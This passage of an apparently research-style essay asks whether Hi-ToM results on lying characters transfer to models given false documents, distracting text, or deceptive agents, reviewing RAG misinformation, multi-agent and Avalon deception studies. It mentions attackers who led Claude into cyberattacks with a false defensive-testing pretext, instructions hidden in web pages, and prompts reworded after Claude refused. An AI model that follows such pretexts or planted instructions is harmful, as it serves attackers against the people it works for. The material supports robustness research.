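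Ordinary conversation has no such rule, and even working out who noticed an event can be difficult. Lei et al. describe a story in which a branch breaks off a tree and the text states that Leonardo doesn't notice. The model still recorded that he saw it, and RecToM gave the wrong answer. You et al. leave degrees of trust, and beliefs that people infer from indirect clues, to future work.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a method called thought-tracing, which might help when there is no rule for trust. The model writes several guesses about what a person believes and gives more weight to those that fit what the person does. For example, if Charlotte went straight to the blue drawer, she probably believed Aiden. Hi-ToM can't test this method well because its characters never look for the object after hearing a claim.

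## Does the result carry over to models that are themselves told falsehoods?

The characters in a Hi-ToM story lie to one another, not to GPT-4. People who use language models usually worry about sources that mislead the model itself, such as a web page with invented figures, a dishonest user, or another AI agent that passes on bad information. The fall in accuracy from zero lies to four does not necessarily carry over to those cases.

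### How much do the two tasks share?

Both tasks require a model to distinguish what someone says from what is true, remember who said it, and judge how much the speaker could know. A model that concludes the pear is in the blue drawer because Aiden said so makes the same mistake as one that repeats an invented figure from a web page. A careful reader also prefers the more recent of two reports for the same reason that, under the exit-order rule, Charlotte trusts someone who left after her.

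A Hi-ToM prompt includes a warning that characters lie, a rule for who believes whom, and a narrator who reports the facts, none of which a web page has. A model that ignored every false claim would also do well with inaccurate web pages, but it would lose track of what deceived characters believe.

Hi-ToM's zeroth-order question, which asks where the pear really is, comes closest to testing what happens when a model is itself told a falsehood. GPT-4 and the larger models of 2026 almost always answered it correctly. Their mistakes were mostly about what the characters believe, and a model given only a false document doesn't have to answer questions about characters' beliefs.

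The result therefore seems unlikely to carry over, but this isn't conclusive because the narrator makes the zeroth-order questions easy. Experiments that add false or distracting statements to a model's own input are better evidence.

### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

Text can reduce a model's accuracy without being false. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) introduced 58,052 arithmetic problems, each containing one irrelevant sentence. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of such sentences using a generator called GSM-DC.

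The generator starts from a diagram of quantities and how they depend on one another. It picks the chain of steps that leads to the answer, then adds quantities that are not on the chain. In one short problem, the Arts Campus has three T&T Supermarkets, and the Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets. The question is how many Zion Markets the Science Park has, and the answer is four. The generator also adds that the Engineering Campus has as many Zion Markets as T&T Supermarkets, which is true in the problem but not needed to answer the question.

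Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with one to 15 irrelevant sentences and two to five reasoning steps, using 100 problems for each combination. They counted a solution as correct only if every equation in it was right. On five-step problems, the accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one irrelevant sentence to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%.

They describe the shape of the decline with a power law. If *m* is the number of irrelevant sentences, the error rate is roughly proportional to

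m^δ

where δ measures how sensitive the model is to distraction. When δ is below 1, each extra sentence adds less error than the one before. Grok's error rate rose from 57% to 81%, so δ = ln(81/57) / ln(15), or about 0.13. With that exponent, the second sentence adds about five percentage points of error and the fifteenth adds less than one. The decline therefore slows down but doesn't stop, and it has no threshold.

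Yang and colleagues report a much larger exponent, 0.49, for Grok on five-step problems. That can't fit these scores, because 15 sentences would then multiply the error rate by about 3.8, raising it from 57% to over 200%. They may have calculated it from a different measure of accuracy. The mismatch matters because their finding that distraction does more harm in longer problems rests partly on the exponent rising from 0.11 at two steps to 0.49 at five.

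All the text added in GSM-DC is true, so the experiment is a useful companion to Hi-ToM, where irrelevant lies such as Emma's remark about the radish might reduce accuracy in the same way. But GSM-DC has no version with false sentences for comparison. Its problems also get longer as sentences are added, and its curve starts at one irrelevant sentence rather than zero.

Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on problems with many irrelevant sentences, and it then solved 78% of distracting problems with up to 15 steps. The same model solved 36% of them when it was trained on clean problems instead. Both versions scored about 82% on clean problems.

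### Speakers who always lie

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. Suppose Ava says, "Ben is a knave," and Ben says, "We are both knights." If Ben were a knight, Ava would be one too, but then her statement that Ben is a knave would have to be true. So Ben is a knave, and Ava is a knight because she told the truth about him.

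More formally, let Bᵢ stand for "person *i* is a knight" and Sᵢ for what that person says. A solution has to make

(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (B_N ⇔ S_N)

true, which means that each person is a knight exactly when their statement is true. There are 2^N combinations to consider, or 256 for eight people. A program can check them without understanding anything about lying, and *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses such a solver to guide models' reasoning.

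In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models on puzzles with two to eight people. No model except OpenAI's o1 solved more than 70% of the two-person puzzles or 11% of the eight-person ones. o1, which reasons at length before it answers, solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles and 67% of puzzles with 18 people.

These falls look steep partly because a model has to identify everyone correctly to get any credit. If errors about different people were independent, the accuracy per person would be the *N*th root of the score:

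| Model | People in the puzzle | Puzzles solved (%) | Implied accuracy per person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models other than o1 | 2 | 70 | 84 |
| Best models other than o1 | 8 | 11 | 76 |
| o1 | 8 | 86 | 98 |
| o1 | 18 | 67 | 98 |

Errors in a logic puzzle aren't independent, since one wrong deduction leads to others. Even so, o1 seems to have handled each person about equally well in puzzles with eight people and puzzles with 18. Its score fell because there were more people to get wrong. For the other models, the scoring accounts for most of the fall. At 84% accuracy per person, they would have solved about 24% of the eight-person puzzles, but they solved only 11%. These scores show no sign of a threshold.

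The puzzles don't separate the effect of false statements from the effect of adding people, because each new person adds both a statement and an unknown, whether that person is a knight or a knave. A better test would keep eight speakers and vary how many of them are knaves. It might well find no effect, because knaves always lie. Once the solver knows that Ben is a knave, it can reverse everything he says and learn as much as it would from a knight. This wouldn't work on real liars, because they mix truth with falsehood.

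Like Hi-ToM, the puzzles give the model a rule for interpreting what people say, but a finding by Xie and colleagues suggests that models may not follow such rules. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on ordinary puzzles, then swapped the definitions so that knights lied and knaves told the truth. Accuracy on the swapped puzzles was close to zero. A model that solved the logic perfectly but kept the usual meanings would label every person wrongly, so the training may have left the models' reasoning intact but taught them to ignore the definitions.

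### False documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents and gives them to a model along with the question. This is the most common way for a model to receive a falsehood that nobody has flagged.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions. For example, "When was Michael Jordan born?" has two right answers, 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. A model gets credit only if it gives all the right answers that its documents support and no wrong ones. The researchers made false documents by replacing the right answer in a real document with a plausible wrong one, such as 1998.

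One experiment used 200 questions, each with two right answers and one document supporting each answer, and added one, two or three false documents. This raised the share of false documents from a third to three fifths. With Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy fell by 46% for both standard methods tested. The paper plots the scores at each step but gives only the total fall in the text, and it doesn't specify whether 46% means percentage points.

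In a second experiment, which serves as a rough control, all the documents were true. One correct answer always had a single supporting document, and the other had one to three. Accuracy fell by up to 8%, mostly because the model left out the answer with less support. Two extra true documents did far less harm than extra false ones, so length can't explain most of the 46%. The comparison is imperfect because a false document adds a third answer that the model has to reject, while the extra true documents only repeat an answer it already has. A model that has accepted two birth years for Michael Jordan also has little reason to reject a third.

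Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, kept the amount of text almost constant by replacing true passages with false ones. Each question came with three passages, of which none, one, two or all three were false. The table gives the share of questions that a model had answered correctly from memory but got wrong after reading the passages:

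| False passages out of three | GPT-4o (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8 | 41.7 |
| 1 | 41.9 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 45.9 | 58.3 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The most surprising result is in the top row, where both models abandoned about four in ten of their correct answers without seeing any false passages. Yigit-Sert took the "true" passages automatically from Wikipedia, so some were probably incomplete or irrelevant. Without this row, readers would have attributed the whole 57% to falsehood, but falsehood accounts for roughly 19 points for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama.

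Yigit-Sert describes a sharp break for Llama at two false passages, but the sample is too small to establish one. Llama had answered only 49 of the 100 questions correctly from memory, so the jump from one false passage to two comes from about five questions. GPT-4o's numbers rise by about three questions, then three, then eight. Statistical tests show that the mix of passages mattered for both models, but a steady rise would fit the data about as well as a threshold.

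The best comparison between true and false text comes from Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, who never showed a model more than one misleading passage at a time. They wrote two misleading passages for each of 959 questions. If the question is about California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, one passage correctly gives the wage for 2016, and the other falsely gives the 2016 wage as the one for 2015. Both point to the same wrong answer. They then tested six open models on the questions that each model could already answer from memory. These are the shares of questions on which the models switched to that wrong answer:

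| What the model read | True passage about something else (%) | False passage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3 | 75.4 |
| Correct passage, then misleading one | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Misleading passage, then correct one | 1.4 | 38.1 |

Falsehood clearly matters here. In the stories, a private truth should be about as hard to follow as a private lie, but in *MisleadQA* the false passage was far more harmful than the true one, even though both contained the same wrong answer. (The passages differ in whether they are about the right year as well as in whether they are true, so the comparison doesn't isolate truth completely.)

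The order of the passages made a large difference when one of them was false. The question came before the passages, so Wang, Chu and colleagues can't tell whether the first passage had more influence because it was first or because it was nearer to the question. Hi-ToM doesn't help separate these explanations, since its question comes after the story.

Telling the models to use only passages that apply to the question, and otherwise to abstain, cut how often the true but misleading passage fooled them by about half, to 15.1%. But correct answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models mostly declined to answer. Even when the only passage was the correct one, their accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3%. Too much suspicion is therefore a mistake both for models that read documents and for models that read Hi-ToM stories, although the right amount differs.

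All six models are fairly small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and they answered without reasoning first. Larger models can also fail badly when the false evidence is elaborate. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) reports that in its hard setting, models' accuracy at recognizing misinformation fell by a relative 43.8% to 82.5% after three rounds of fabricated evidence. A model that started at 80% would end up between 14% and 45%.

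Two of the models in *MisleadQA* have also taken the Hi-ToM test, which allows a small direct check on transfer. With built-in reasoning off, Qwen3-32B scored slightly higher than Qwen3-8B on Hi-ToM in Gong and colleagues' tests, 58.6% against 55.8%. If the same skill protected a model against false documents, the larger model should resist them at least as well. Instead, a false passage alone misled it on 85.4% of questions, compared with 63.7% for the smaller model. When the correct passage was also present, the figures were 27.5% and 14.7%. This is only weak evidence against transfer, because the two models come from one family and each faced a different selection of questions.

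### Groups with unreliable members

In some systems, several language-model agents exchange messages to agree on an answer to a task. The falsehoods then come from other agents, and a group can have a threshold even when a single reader doesn't.

To see why, suppose seven agents vote and the right answer needs four votes to win. Each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and the liars all vote for the same wrong answer.

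| Liars among seven agents | Chance that the right answer gets a majority (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97 |
| 1 | 90 |
| 2 | 74 |
| 3 | 41 |
| 4 | 0 |

The first liar lowers accuracy by 7 points, and the third lowers it by 33. In GSM-DC, by contrast, each extra distraction did less harm than the last. Computer scientists have a similar limit for systems with Byzantine faults, in which faulty parts may send arbitrary false messages. In the classical result, the parts can reliably agree only if fewer than a third of them are faulty, so a group of seven can tolerate two.

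*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of language models do far better than this. The researchers arranged seven agents in different networks and made between one and six of them "malicious". In the main results, with six malicious agents, the groups still reached the right answer on ten math problems 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the network. Groups of traditional agents, whose answers the researchers supplied directly, failed once more than two or three were malicious.

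The malicious agents were probably not liars, however. Zheng and colleagues used a stronger model for the good agents and a weaker one for the malicious agents, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo. When six of the seven agents were malicious, 63% to 71% of the answers were right before the agents exchanged any messages. If the malicious agents had always answered wrongly, at most one in seven, or 14%, would have been right. Even if the strong agent was always right, the malicious ones must have been right more than half the time.

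The bad agents were much worse on the second task, which tests whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. Only 23% to 34% of the first answers were right. The groups' results depended heavily on which agents could talk to each other. In a star-shaped network, where every message passes through a central agent, the group answered nine of the ten questions correctly when the good agent was at the center, but only one when a bad agent was. Where a falsehood enters a group may matter as much as how many members spread it, though this is based on only ten questions.

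Zheng and colleagues also tried giving more weight to confident agents, using a small classifier to estimate confidence from a model's internal activity. In that test, exactly one in seven first answers was right, as would happen if one agent were always right and the other six always wrong, but the group still chose the right answer to all ten questions in every network. This method works only if the agents that are wrong are also unsure. A deliberate liar knows the right answer, so the classifier might rate it as confident.

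Unlike this experiment, *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) treats faulty and adversarial agents as separate groups. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) varied the share of Byzantine agents in groups that had to settle on a number, and counted a decision as valid only if an honest agent had initially proposed that number. Groups that failed usually never reached agreement; less often, they agreed on an invalid number. An accuracy score would treat both as wrong answers, but a group that gets stuck is often less dangerous than one that confidently adopts a falsehood.

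That paper also cites two findings with different implications. Wolf and colleagues found in 2025 that a single deceptive agent cancelled the benefit of combining several models. If that holds generally, the first liar does most of the damage. Grötschla and colleagues found that coordination gets worse as groups grow, so adding a liar could do harm partly by making the group larger. The right control is to add an honest agent instead, or to replace an honest agent with a liar so that the group stays the same size. Zheng and colleagues fixed the size at seven, but without results for each number of real liars, we still don't know how performance declines as the number of liars increases.

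### Learning to recognize a liar

Hi-ToM's characters have a rule for whom to believe, while retrieved documents usually offer few clues about who wrote them. A conversation with a deceptive partner falls between these cases because the model has no rule but can judge the partner's behavior. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model for this situation.

By their working definition, an agent deceives a target when it intentionally leads the target to form or keep a belief that the agent believes is false, to advance its own goal. As in van Ditmarsch's definition of a lie, the speaker's belief matters rather than the truth. But this definition also requires an intention and a goal, and it doesn't require a false statement, so misleading a listener with carefully chosen facts counts as deception. Aiden's claim about the pear barely qualifies, because the story never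 gives him a reason to mislead anyone.

The researchers used a simplified version of the board game Avalon. Three of the five players are Good and two are Evil, and only the Evil players know who is who. In each round, a leader picks a team for a quest, and each member secretly plays a card marked "pass" or "fail". One "fail" card ruins the quest. Good players always pass, while Evil players can fail a quest or pass it to avoid suspicion. Everyone then discusses what happened. The first side to win three quests wins the game. One Good player, the Investigator, has to name the two Evil players.

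Language models wrote the dialogue for 250 games, which contain 5,000 utterances. For 4,000 of these, the data include one of 37 tactics, such as evidence sharing, half-truths or reverse accusations. Saad and colleagues arranged the tactics in a grid by how the speaker treats information and what the speaker wants socially. Four of the tactics show how wide the range is:

| Tactic | Treatment of information | Social goal |
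|---|---|---|
| Truthful misdirection | Openly shares facts | Undermine others |
| Cherry-picking | Selects or emphasizes facts | Exploit a situation |
| Vague filler | Doesn't care what is true | Protect oneself |
| Hard lying | Asserts what is false | Undermine others |

The other 1,000 utterances are the Investigator's, and each comes with written reasoning. For every other player, the reasoning includes the best case that the player is Good, the best case that the player is Evil, a level of suspicion, and what the player believes. For strongly suspected players, it also covers what the player wants the Investigator to believe. This is a nested belief like those in Hi-ToM, but here the reader is part of the chain.

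GPT-5.4 wrote this reasoning without seeing who was Evil, and it named both Evil players at the end of 93.2% of the games. Selection raised that figure somewhat, because GPT-5.4 wrote two versions each time and another model, which knew the roles, broke ties in favor of the version closer to the truth. Two people who didn't know the roles chose the same version as that model in 96 and 97 of 100 cases, so the choice probably didn't depend much on knowing the roles.

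Saad and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on 225 of the games. It first learned to imitate the written reasoning, then practiced with rewards for, among other things, naming the right players. They tested it on the remaining 25 games:

| Model | Games with both Evil players correctly named (of 25) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
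| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, same prompt | 12 |

(Claude's instructions had slightly different wording, because it refused to continue in 16 of the games under the original ones.)

A player who ignored the conversation and guessed among the pairs that the quest results allow would be right in about 32% of games across the whole set, or eight in 25. The best models therefore got useful information from the conversation. But with 25 games, a lead of two means very little, and the trained model's gain of six games over its untrained version is only borderline. The trained model is also the best of several versions, and the researchers trained it only once.

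The results on games between people are weaker. In 20 games with six human players, the same trained model named exactly the right pair in seven. Untrained Qwen3-8B did so in four with the same prompt and in eight with a different one. Saad and colleagues emphasize another measure, F1, which combines the share of accusations that are right with the share of Evil players that the model accuses. F1 over all rounds rose from 0.43 to 0.58 with training.

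That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because F1 can reward a model for accusing more people. The Investigator has five possible suspects in these games, and two are Evil. Accusing all five every time gives a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2 × 0.4 × 1 / (0.4 + 1) ≈ 0.57.

The trained model scored 0.58, which is close to but no better than the score of an Investigator who accuses everyone. It named an average of 2.4 players per round, compared with about 1.6 for the untrained model. Training on games written by language models may have led it to accuse more players without making it much better at judging them.

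*AVCORP* always has two liars and includes no matching games in which everyone is honest. All the trained versions also learned the nested beliefs, so the experiment can't show whether thinking about what a suspect wants the Investigator to believe helped. Comparing them with a version trained on the same games without those beliefs would be the most direct test so far of whether the skill that Hi-ToM measures protects a model from deception.

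### Which kinds of false input does the story result inform?

Hi-ToM is most relevant to a model that reads other people's conversations. Suppose a supplier privately tells one customer that a part is out of stock and tells another that it is available. An assistant that summarizes the messages has to keep the two customers' beliefs separate, as GPT-4 had to with Charlotte's and Emma's. An agent that coordinates others also has to remember which of them received a false report before it sends a correction. The group experiments scored the group's final answer, so none of them measured whether any agent knew what the others believed.

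The result is also relevant to long inputs full of irrelevant statements, but GSM-DC is better evidence for those because it includes a known number of distractions, up to 15, and no lying.

Hi-ToM is a poor guide to how models handle false documents and dishonest users. Saad and colleagues mention a case in which attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate cybersecurity firm on defensive tests, and Claude then carried out their cyberattacks. Claude had no narrator to contradict the attackers and no note explaining whom to trust. It had to doubt a claim about its own situation, which even a model with a perfect score on fourth-order beliefs might not do. Instructions hidden in a web page are even less like Hi-ToM's tasks, because they are meant to change what a model does, whatever it believes.

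We also can't use the 32-point fall to estimate the effect of four false statements elsewhere. In *MisleadQA*, one false passage changed three quarters of the answers when the model read nothing else, but only about 4% when a correct passage came first. The effect depended heavily on what else the model had read and in what order, which a count of false statements doesn't capture.

A fairly simple experiment could connect the two settings by removing the narrator's lines about the last moves from the pear story and having Aiden and Isabella each tell the model where the pear is. The model would have to work out whom to believe from the order in which they left. If the models that do best at this are also best at tracking what Charlotte believes, that would be some reason to think both tasks use the same skill.
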